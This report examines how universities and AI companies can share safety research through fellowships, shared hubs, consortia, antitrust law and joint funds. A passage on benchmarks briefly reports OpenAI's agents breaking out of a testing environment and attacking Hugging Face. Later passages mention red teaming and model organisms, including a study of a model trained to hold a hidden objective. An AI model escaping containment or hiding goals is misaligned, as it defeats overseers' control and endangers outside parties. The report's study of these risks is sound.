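Fellowships bring in many of the researchers. MATS, a training programme, matches new researchers with mentors from companies, non-profits and universities for about three months. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays outsiders to spend several months on safety projects with mentors from the company. If closeness mainly helps people to find each other, as at Jussieu, a stay of a few months could provide much of the benefit of a permanent desk. Fellows also arrive with a project and a mentor obliged to discuss it, which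 a landlord can't provide.

The jobs that former fellows take can overstate a programme's success. The selection problem seen in science parks is even clearer here, because a competitive programme picks people who already want to work in AI safety and are good at it. Many would have found such jobs anyway. Comparing their careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a fairer estimate of how many of the fellows' jobs plausibly resulted from the programme.

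Where fellows work after the fellowship also matters. When a doctoral student takes a job at an AI company, the company benefits, and perhaps AI safety does too, but her university loses a researcher. She may become a useful contact for her old department, but if most fellows make the same move, the hub is working as a recruitment channel. Staff moving to companies is also one of the routes to capture.

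A hub that claims to link universities with companies should therefore be able to state how many of its people are university staff. No university has a stake in LISA or Constellation comparable to Humboldt's at Adlershof. A count of university staff should exclude people with doctorates who have left academia. It should give little weight to students on fellowships, who belong to a university but can't commit a department to anything, or to professors who use their desks at the hub only twice a year.

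The Jussieu figures give a rough idea of why the number matters. About 0.4% of all pairs of laboratories there published together in any given year. If sharing a building made that 3.5 times as likely, the rate would rise to 1.4%, adding one collaboration a year for every hundred pairs. A hub with 30 tenant groups has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so it would gain about four collaborations a year. But the hub is meant to connect university groups with other kinds of tenant, and only *u* × (*n* − *u*) of the pairs do that, where *u* is the number of university groups among *n* tenants.

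| University groups among 30 tenants | Pairs that cross the gap | Extra collaborations across it per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 81 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 176 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.3 |

With one university group, the founder would wait more than three years for a single extra collaboration. This estimate comes from laboratories in Paris, not AI safety groups, and it is probably too optimistic, because the pairs brought together by the asbestos problem are likely to have started below 0.4%. A manager who makes deliberate introductions might do better than chance, but can't introduce a company to university groups that aren't there.

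Another reason to look beyond the field's existing members is that people in AI safety often already know each other from conferences, fellowships and previous jobs. At Jussieu, physical proximity helped least where people had other ways of meeting. It is therefore better to give a free desk to a psychologist or chip design expert who has never met anyone from an AI company than to another alignment researcher who already has friends at several.

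### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

The most ambitious kind of shared site would employ the researchers as well as house them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to models through agreements with the leading developers. Leading experts, including some who wouldn't otherwise work on safety, would work there on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Governments such as those of the United States and Britain would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and membership would broaden later.

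Unlike an ordinary hub, such a laboratory would spare university researchers from needing their own computing budgets, and it could negotiate access once for everybody. But Ho and colleagues raise two serious objections to their own proposal.

One objection is that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies. People who work beside the developers may understand the systems better, and a company needs staff who can recognise a danger. Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles. That would help, although a researcher with two employers needs to know which of them can stop her publishing. Companies also have an interest in making this objection, and the paper by Ho and colleagues has several authors who worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Losing researchers would be less of a worry if the laboratory recruited mainly from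 universities.

The other objection is that companies may refuse to lend their models, for the same security reasons that make them wary of a lone professor. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing up information, controlling how people use the models, and reviewing work internally in a way that still subjects it to scientific scrutiny. They add that researchers need a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to study its internal workings, but may not need those of the newest and most sensitive models.

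The professor might benefit from this, since saved copies of a model from two years ago could be enough for her study, and a company has less reason to guard them.

Unlike CERN, which owns its accelerators, an AI safety laboratory would borrow its most important equipment from companies that could stop lending it. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the best way to do safety research. Governments should at least have signed access agreements, with a notice period long enough to finish a study, before they pay for a building. Otherwise they would have an expensive research hub with a powerful computer but no guaranteed access to the companies' equipment.

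### Choosing a site and running it

The science-park studies don't give a simple rule for where to put a hub. Albahari and colleagues report that firms in less technologically developed regions gain more from being on a park, presumably because they have fewer other ways to meet people. By that reasoning, Berkeley needs another hub less than most places do. But in a city with no AI company, professors at a hub would have no company researchers to meet. A reasonable compromise is to rent near the companies and reserve space for visitors from universities farther away. For local academics, a short walk to the hub matters more than its address, since someone who teaches three days a week won't often cross a city for a chance conversation.

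Tenants should differ from each other but have some reason to talk. Albahari and colleagues review an American study of 60 park firms, in which sales grew faster where neighbours had related and complementary businesses. A Spanish study in the same review found that firms that did no research of their own gained nothing from being in a park. A safety hub could apply both findings by asking each applicant what research it does and which current tenants it would like to work with. The hub should also seat groups that don't know each other close together, because putting the universities on one floor and the companies on another would waste most of the benefit.

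University groups will often need subsidised desks, since few research grants cover rent in central London or Berkeley. A flat discount mostly attracts people who want a cheap office. The hub could instead offer university groups free desks for a year, on condition that they use them. The evidence from Jussieu supports a time limit, because established partners can keep working together from a distance and the desk can then go to someone new. Companies can pay full price, as long as this gives them no say over who sits nearby.

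Visitor rules have to let people in without exposing the companies' confidential work. A hub can admit any registered guest to an open area for meals, talks and ordinary work, and keep anything confidential in a locked room. If every visitor has to sign a company's nondisclosure agreement to enter, the hub will lose the casual visits it exists for, and a remark a student hears over coffee may restrict what she can put in her thesis.

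If a site's manager can report the occupancy rate but can't name a project that began with an introduction there, the site is now only renting out space. In a Turkish study covered by Albahari and colleagues, tenants interacted more when their own managers attended the park's activities and spent more time on site. So a founder should also worry if nobody attends the talks, the university desks go unused, or the tenants find all their new partners elsewhere.

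## Setting up a consortium of companies and universities

A consortium commits its members to a research programme, whereas a shared building only helps them meet. It suits research that several companies and universities want but none could do as well alone. The founder has to choose a problem, admit members, set fees and voting rights, and find staff without getting the companies into trouble under competition law.

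The best-known research consortium is SEMATECH. Fourteen American chip makers, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987, when Japanese firms were overtaking them. The US Department of Defense contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies together put in roughly as much.

### Choosing a problem that rivals can share

SEMATECH's founders planned to develop manufacturing processes together in their own factory in Austin, Texas. But the members competed on how cheaply and reliably they could make chips, so the best had little reason to show the others their methods. Within a few years SEMATECH was concentrating on the firms that supplied its members with machines and materials, paying them to improve their equipment and testing the results.

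*SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes this as a move from horizontal collaboration, among rivals, to vertical collaboration, between firms and their suppliers. The members all needed good machines, and a better machine helped each of them without revealing what any of them did with it. SEMATECH still wasted some money on chip-printing machines from GCA, a company that closed in 1993.

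In AI, the way a company trains its best model is like the secret manufacturing process, while safety tests, software for reading a model's internals, and secure places to run dangerous experiments are like the machines. A founder should look for a problem in this second group.

A founder might reshape a request that companies would refuse, such as the professor's request for saved copies of a half-trained model. No company will give copies of its flagship model to a consortium that includes its competitors, but the members could pay to train a smaller model for research, keep every saved copy, and document the data. Felstead lists the joint development of models for safety evaluation among the ways AI companies could work together. A smaller model would answer only part of the professor's question, since it might never learn to recognise a test, but she could start work without negotiating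 with a company's security team.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, chose a problem its members could work on together. Academics and company engineers in its safety working group built a common test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) presented a trial version with about 43,000 test items in seven hazard categories and warned readers not to use it to judge whether a system was safe.

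MLCommons released the first full version, AILuminate, in December 2024. It had about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons kept half of the prompts private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Other AI models judge the answers, and each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. To be graded Excellent, a system must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a set of reference models, so a system graded Good is roughly as safe as those models, which may not be very safe.

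A consortium is well placed to run such a test, because customers wouldn't trust one company to grade its rivals. But members agree most easily on a test that none of them minds taking, and some of the companies whose models MLCommons grades also help to pay for it. Keeping the prompts private prevents cheating, but it doesn't stop members from preferring an easy test. Asking a chatbot for bomb-making instructions reveals little about whether an autonomous agent would break out of a testing environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

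### Admitting members

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms, because its purpose was to help them compete with Japan. An AI safety consortium should also choose its members to suit its purpose. Existing bodies have made very different choices about whom to admit.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build frontier models. A small group like this can discuss things that companies wouldn't raise in front of outsiders. Some of the Forum's early work went into a common definition of red teaming (structured attempts to find harmful behaviour in a system) and a process for members to tell each other about vulnerabilities, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. The Forum could still be a convenient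 place for a university to find several companies at once.

The Partnership on AI took the opposite approach. It admitted universities and many non-profits, and divided its board equally between companies and others. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. In *Access Now resigns from the Partnership on AI* (2020), it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban forms of facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, a position the Partnership did not take.

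This is one departing member's account, and many other non-profits stayed. But it describes a weakness in any consortium whose main activity is discussion. Academics and campaigners can hold half the seats and still have no effect if the companies can ignore the consortium's conclusions. The founding agreement could require each company to reply publicly to a recommendation within, say, 90 days. The companies could still refuse to follow it, but their refusal and stated reasons would be public.

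The South Korean government put its own AI Safety Institute at the centre of a consortium. Twenty-four companies, universities and research organisations joined when the institute opened in November 2024. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory, so the consortium had a host with staff and equipment from the start. This saves years of setting up, but members who are unhappy with the host have no alternative within the consortium.

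A university founding a consortium will usually benefit more from a few committed companies than from a long list of nominal members. Two companies willing to assign engineers to a project can test whether the idea works. The agreement should let others join later on the same terms, so that the early members don't control a resource the whole field needs.

### Fees and votes

Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $3 billion therefore paid only 0.5%, while one with $20 million would have paid 5%. The scheme raised a lot of money from large firms without making any one of them pay for everyone else, but it was a bad deal for small firms. A minimum fee that Google would hardly notice could similarly exclude a start-up that makes safety tools, and universities shouldn't have to pay in cash.

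The fee also has to buy something. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* publishes its prices:

| Level | Yearly fee | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to lectures and the annual summit, logo display, discounts on some executive courses |
| Associate | $150,000 | The above, plus recruitment access, a yearly meeting with faculty and involvement in one research theme |
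| Strategic | $300,000 | The above, plus a second research theme, a second yearly meeting, work with several research groups and named support for research or a scholar |

Associate and Strategic members can also send a visiting scholar for another $75,000. For its money, a company gets the attention of professors and a chance to recruit their students, but not exclusive findings, because the results of research paid for by members go to all members and to the public.

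Almost all these benefits go from the university to the company. The price list doesn't require members to provide models, data or computing power, so even a dozen Strategic members might not get the professor the material she needs. A safety consortium could let companies pay part of their fee in kind. It would then have to agree on how to value these contributions, because a company will naturally value its computing time at the price it charges customers rather than at its cost.

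Member companies vote on research projects at the industry-university cooperative research centres of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds science. Stanford's list doesn't include such a vote. NSF pays some of the cost of running a centre, and the companies' fees pay for most of the research. The companies sit on an industry advisory board, which usually meets twice a year. Professors present results and propose new projects, the companies comment, the professors answer, and the companies vote on what to fund.

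If ten companies each pay $50,000 and a project costs $100,000, together they can fund five projects. Each company sees the results of all five for half the price of one, and the professors get regular criticism from people who might use their work. NSF also has an outside evaluator follow each centre, so that someone other than the director and the members can notice when meetings go badly.

This works well when the companies want to know the answer. They are less likely to vote for a study of whether their own products mislead users, and such a proposal can lose every year because they are all reluctant, even if they never coordinate. Under the neutrality test, a board on which only companies vote lets the companies as a group set the agenda. A safety consortium that borrows the NSF model should therefore set aside part of the budget, perhaps a third, for projects that the academic members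 choose without the companies' approval. The companies would still influence most of the programme, which is fair because they pay for it.

### Staffing the work

SEMATECH had permanent staff but relied heavily on engineers whom member companies lent it for months or a few years. These engineers knew what their employers needed and took what they had learned back to them. SEMATECH's first chief executive was Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel and an inventor of the integrated circuit, whom the other members could respect even though he came from a competitor.

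An AI safety consortium will need to borrow engineers from companies, because few academics have trained a frontier model. An engineer on loan can build the tools and explain how a training system works, but she shouldn't decide whether her employer's model passed a test, because she still depends on that employer for her next promotion. The director and the people who write up results should work for the consortium or a university. A professor who spends two years writing shared software may have little to show a promotion committee, so the university should agree beforehand to count the work.

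### Does a consortium lead to more research?

Companies that join a consortium may cut their own research budgets. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested this by comparing research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and at other American chip makers, before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to reduce their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

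They considered two explanations for why firms and a government might form such a body. If each firm spends too little on research because rivals benefit from its discoveries, a consortium could commit them all to spending more. If firms instead waste money repeating each other's experiments, it could let them share the work and spend less. The fall in spending favours the second explanation. It also weakens the case for a government subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing have a good reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

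The estimate is limited because firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the comparison missed. Better machines from SEMATECH's suppliers could also have helped nonmembers. And we can't tell from a fall in spending whether the members lost any useful research.

That last question matters more in safety research than in chip making, because repeating a safety test can be useful. If two companies independently test for the same dangerous capability, one may catch what the other missed. If both hand the job to a consortium and shrink their own safety teams, they save money but lose the second check. A founder can ask members to report each year how many people work on the subject in-house. If those numbers fall as the consortium grows, the university members should find out why before they judge the programme a success.

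### Why rivals fear competition law

A research contract between one university and one AI company rarely raises problems under competition law, because the two don't usually sell competing products. Once a second AI company joins, the consortium's founding document becomes an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits those that restrain trade.

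American courts normally treat a plain agreement to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal in itself (*per se*) and don't consider arguments about its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead explains how well-meant safety work could violate antitrust law. Two companies might agree to delay a release until they understand a new risk, which limits output. They might set a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford more testing, which is price fixing. They might decide that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. Or their engineers might mention a launch date while comparing test results, which could make it easier for the companies to coordinate without a formal agreement.

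He thinks that most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would probably survive an antitrust challenge. But a company can spend a lot of money on a case that it wins. State attorneys general can sue as well as the federal government, and so can private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases.

A recent lawsuit has made the worry less hypothetical. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models, and the heads of several rivals responded favourably. Six days later, paying subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,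 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Nobody has shown that there was such an agreement, and public approval of an essay falls short of a contract.

Using a neutral intermediary doesn't necessarily reduce the legal risk. The Legal 500 also describes a case alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room rates by giving private data to the same pricing software. In July 2026 a federal appeals court allowed the case to continue, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying data too. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. Safety data differs from room prices, but a consortium that collects confidential plans from several AI companies and sends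 back recommendations should still get legal advice before it starts.

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious idea, which Felstead takes from a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett. Each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test everyone's models. If any company's model failed, they would all pause certain work. The companies would never make a deal with each other, but one company's failure would still stop another's research, so a court might see the scheme as an output restriction. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests could help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but no court has ruled on such a scheme.

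### What the research statute protects

Congress has already dealt with a version of this problem. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1993, aimed to stop the fear of lawsuits from discouraging joint research. It gives such ventures three kinds of help:

- Courts must judge a contract to carry out a joint research venture under the rule of reason, so it can't be illegal *per se*.
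- A venture that notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, can limit what it might have to pay. Successful plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. If a court found that a registered venture had caused $10 million of harm, it would owe $10 million instead of $30 million.
- A venture that wins its case may be able to recover its legal fees.

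The statute covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that it would probably protect companies that design a red-teaming method together or compare technical measures of a model's reliability. The statute doesn't protect agreements that restrict the sale of a member's products or divide up markets. It also doesn't cover exchanges about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably requires them. Because the protection applies to making or performing a contract, a loose understanding between researchers may not qualify, so a consortium should write down what it does.

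So the statute protects much of what a research consortium would want to do, but not an agreed slowdown. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, likewise finds that the statute only partly protects companies that want to slow development together. It contrasts a promise to slow down jointly with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A consortium of companies and universities should easily be able to choose the second kind of promise.

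### Proposals to change the rules

Felstead's 2025 paper offers several reforms as starting points for discussion. Congress could amend the NCRPA to allow agreed pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. It could also exempt sharing information about frontier model risks, much as a 2015 law exempts companies that warn each other about cyberattacks.

The two agencies could also act without Congress by replacing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for low-risk arrangements, such as research where at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one. Felstead doubts that those limits would help AI companies, presumably because so few are at the frontier, and suggests a safe harbour written for safety research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's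 *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were working on new guidelines by July 2026.

A consortium can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before it begins. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that AI companies had not used the procedure because they feared the department would decline to say, leaving them uncertain and more visible. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Still, this is the most practical of his proposals for a founder, because a narrow plan for joint tests with universities is easy to present to the department and the founder doesn't have to wait for a new law.

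FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that the combination would protect established companies from newcomers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust work under the previous administration, agreed that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

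Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, disagreed. They proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The argument was still going on in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

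The critics are probably right that joint research doesn't need a broad antitrust exemption. Existing law leaves plenty of room for joint experiments, and a broad exemption could shelter deals that have little to do with safety. Agreements between companies to pause development are a harder case, because current law may well prohibit them even when they would prevent a disaster. But governments can require a pause by law, which would remove the antitrust problem, and a research consortium can begin without solving that problem.

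The next table sorts a consortium's likely activities by risk. The assessments mostly follow Felstead and Mondaq, while the precautions are suggestions for a founder to discuss with a lawyer.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a shared safety test | Low | Sign a contract and notify the agencies under the NCRPA |
| Sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low if the content is technical | Remove prices, customers and launch dates |
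| Testing members' unreleased models | Moderate, since rivals could infer each other's plans | Let university or consortium staff run the tests, and give each company only its own confidential results |
| Setting a safety standard for release | Higher, since it could delay or exclude a rival | Publish the standard, let outsiders comment and leave the release decision to each company |
| Agreeing to pause development | High | Leave it to governments |

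A lawyer should see the agenda before any meeting between companies, and someone should keep minutes. University members are useful because they can see confidential material from several companies without competing with any of them, but their presence doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. European and Asian members will also be subject to their own countries' competition laws, so the consortium can't rely on American legal advice alone.

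### Changing course and closing

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium shows what can happen when one party controls a consortium's purpose. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members. It was part of the new US AI Safety Institute, which had $10 million, about a dozen staff and no power to regulate, according to Araujo and colleagues. The consortium's first working groups covered the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, tests of dangerous capabilities, red teaming, and safety and security.

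The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and that March *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful AI Models* (Knight, 2025) reported that NIST had sent members a new version of their research agreement. The new version removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills requested of members. It also made reducing ideological bias a priority and dropped earlier language about tracing where digital content comes from. In June the Commerce Department renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

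The consortium survived as the NIST AI Consortium, and its planned work is still relevant to safety. But a member who had joined to work on fairness could do little except accept the new terms or leave. In a consortium where one side writes the agreement, a change of government can change the research programme without a vote by the members. A founder can't stop a government from changing its priorities, but can write into the agreement that projects already under way will finish on their original terms.

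SEMATECH also changed, but its members had more control over the change. In 1994 its board decided to do without federal money after 1996, and the consortium, which was founded to help American companies beat foreign ones, later admitted foreign firms. This was a reasonable response to the industry's recovery, but it also shows how easily a consortium can find a new purpose once it has a building, a staff and a budget.

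NSF makes that harder for its centres by funding them in phases of several years, after which a centre must run on its members' money or close. A safety consortium could set an end date after five years and continue only if the company members and the university members each vote to renew it. Three years might be better for a consortium built around one test, because AI systems may become too capable for the test long before five years have passed.

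Members should decide whether to renew the consortium by looking at what people outside its management have used. If several research groups rely on its tools and companies have fixed faults found with its tests, the members have a reason to continue. If it has mainly produced meetings, they should probably stop. The founding agreement should say who will look after the software and saved models if the consortium closes, who will delete the confidential data, and how long students will keep their funding. It should also require companies to give a year's notice before leaving, so that doctoral students don't suddenly lose their funding when a company has a bad quarter.

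## Running a shared research fund

A shared research fund requires less cooperation than a consortium. Companies pay in, an administrator chooses the projects, and the researchers stay in their own laboratories. It suits work that lacks only money, such as the $300,000 study that one researcher had to drop. It also makes the link between a company and the people who study its products less direct, which matters because studies that a company sponsors tend to favour it.

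The money goes through six steps, and a donor could tilt the research at any of them:

1. The administrator collects the donations. A donor who pays for several years in advance has less leverage than one who decides each spring whether to pay again.
2. Somebody chooses the questions that the fund will consider.
3. The administrator publishes a call for proposals with the questions, the maximum grant and the deadline, or invites particular groups to apply.
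4. Reviewers score the proposals.
5. A committee decides how far down the ranking the money will go, and the administrator signs contracts with the winners' universities.
6. The administrator checks the progress of each project before paying the next instalment.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a founder of Skype). The Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. The companies had recently promised the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Frontier Model Forum saw the fund as an important part of keeping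 that promise.

The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, administered the fund. The fund had an advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grant-makers and people from AI companies, so the donors could give advice from the start.

The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first grants went to researchers the fund had approached itself. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. Inviting applicants is quick, but it shuts out anyone the administrator hasn't heard of. The fund also paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so a professor who wanted copies of a half-trained model would have been ineligible.

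Some of the early work was clearly useful to companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help with a bacterial attack.

Open calls followed in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year, and the fund's biosecurity call had the same terms. A third call, on AI agents and synthetic media, had a limit of $500,000. In all three, the fund promised that it was "independent of its funders" and that applicants critical of the donors could still receive grants. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

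The deadlines fell in January 2025. In June, before the fund had announced any winners, Meridian said it was closing. The Forum took over and in November awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities among them: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The other seven are non-profits and companies, including SecureBio and Nemesys again. The universities' share is modest for a fund that its founders had justified by the need for new academic research.

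The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, which would leave less than $3 million before administrative costs. In the same report, however, the Forum's executive director says more than $10 million has already been allocated. Administrative costs might explain the difference, but the report has no separate accounts for the fund. A page listing donations, grants and running costs would show whether they do. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

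### What changed when Meridian left

Meridian's closure left the Forum, the companies' own association, in charge of the fund. Four of the Forum's six board members work for companies that gave money to the fund. The philanthropic donors and the universities have no seats.

Suppose a grantee publishes an embarrassing result about an Anthropic model. Under Meridian, she would have applied to a non-profit that AI companies funded but did not run for her next grant. Now she would apply to an organisation whose board includes Anthropic's head of global affairs. She might soften her conclusions without anyone asking her to, even if he would never see her application or would admire her work if he did.

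The second round is a poor test of this danger because the researchers wrote their proposals before the change. The grants do include work that could produce awkward findings, such as a project by FAR.AI on the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities. Any future rounds will be more informative.

The Frontier Model Forum has stated few safeguards for choosing grantees. Its December 2025 announcement called the review "rigorous" and listed the winners' names and project titles, but it did not name the reviewers or say whether donors' employees took part. The Forum has been more specific about safeguards for a separate laboratory study, which it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The study tests whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether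 and when to release them, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

That board exists to stop dangerous information from getting out, so it doesn't protect against pressure from donors. But if the Forum can let outsiders make the final decision on a sensitive publication, it could also let outsiders make the final decision on grants.

A founder can prepare for an administrator's closure by naming a successor in the donor agreement. The successor should be a university, a foundation or another body that the donors don't run. Otherwise, the donors may have to find one in a hurry, and their own trade association will often be the easiest choice.

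### The British and Canadian programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a government-led fund supported by companies. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and UK AISI researchers offered advice, according to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Credits of that size matter to academics, but they are only useful for work that runs on Amazon's machines.

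By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, handles OpenAI's grant. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the institute selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

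This is more believable for the first round because OpenAI announced its donation five months after applications had closed, too late to influence which questions the institute asked or who applied. The same will be harder to show for a later round, when everyone will know who the donors are.

Another round may take a while. In February the government expected to open one that summer. By August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it still expected to run other academic grant schemes. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, but the plans reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* did not include a new round of the Alignment Project. Even if a government protects a fund from its company donors, researchers may not know whether there will be any money next year.

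Canada divides the work differently. When it created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, it had CIFAR run a programme for academic researchers. The National Research Council, a government agency, handles projects that the government directs. This lets officials get answers to their own questions without making every professor work on them. The institute also contributed up to $1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, reserved for Canadian projects. Reserving money by country is fairly harmless because it limits who can do the research but not what they can find.

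| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | CIFAR's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | AI companies and philanthropic donors | UK government and partners, including AI companies | Canadian government |
| Who runs it | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | CIFAR |
| Typical grants | $350,000 to $600,000 in the 2024 cyber and biosecurity calls | £50,000 to £1 million | Varies by scheme |
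| Main risk to independence | The donors oversee the administrator | The government changes its priorities | The government changes its priorities |

### Who names the questions

The call for proposals may influence research more than the reviewers do, because reviewers can only choose from what people submit. The AI Safety Fund's calls listed questions such as whether models can find new software vulnerabilities and whether they contain knowledge of how to get around controls on dangerous viruses. The fund welcomed other relevant topics, but an applicant who needs the money will probably pick something on the list.

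Companies that fund researchers directly have even more control. In 2026 OpenAI started a fellowship for outside researchers, with a stipend, mentors and computing support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists the company's priority areas, including safety evaluation, robustness and oversight of AI agents. Fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service. It suggests topics but also invites other ideas. Both programs are reasonable ways to get more safety research done, but in each the company decides whom to support and what to encourage.

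An independent fund can do more good by paying for work that companies neglect. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for such work in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. In three areas they found few papers or none, and doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to write them:

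- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem
- the safety of many AI systems interacting with each other
- safety by design, which means building systems so that they are safe from the start

This map is now out of date. Anthropic has since published more on model organisms, including a 2025 study in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. A fund that still treated the topic as neglected might pay academics to repeat what a company is already doing with better equipment.

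*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger count that found different gaps. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The study found large gaps in research on what happens after release, including persuasive and addictive features, misinformation, copyright, and the use of AI in healthcare and finance. Several of these topics could lead to lawsuits or lower sales, which may be why companies publish little about them.

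A fund should ask companies what they are already working on before it publishes a call for proposals, because papers don't show what a company studies in private. It should not let companies remove questions from the call.

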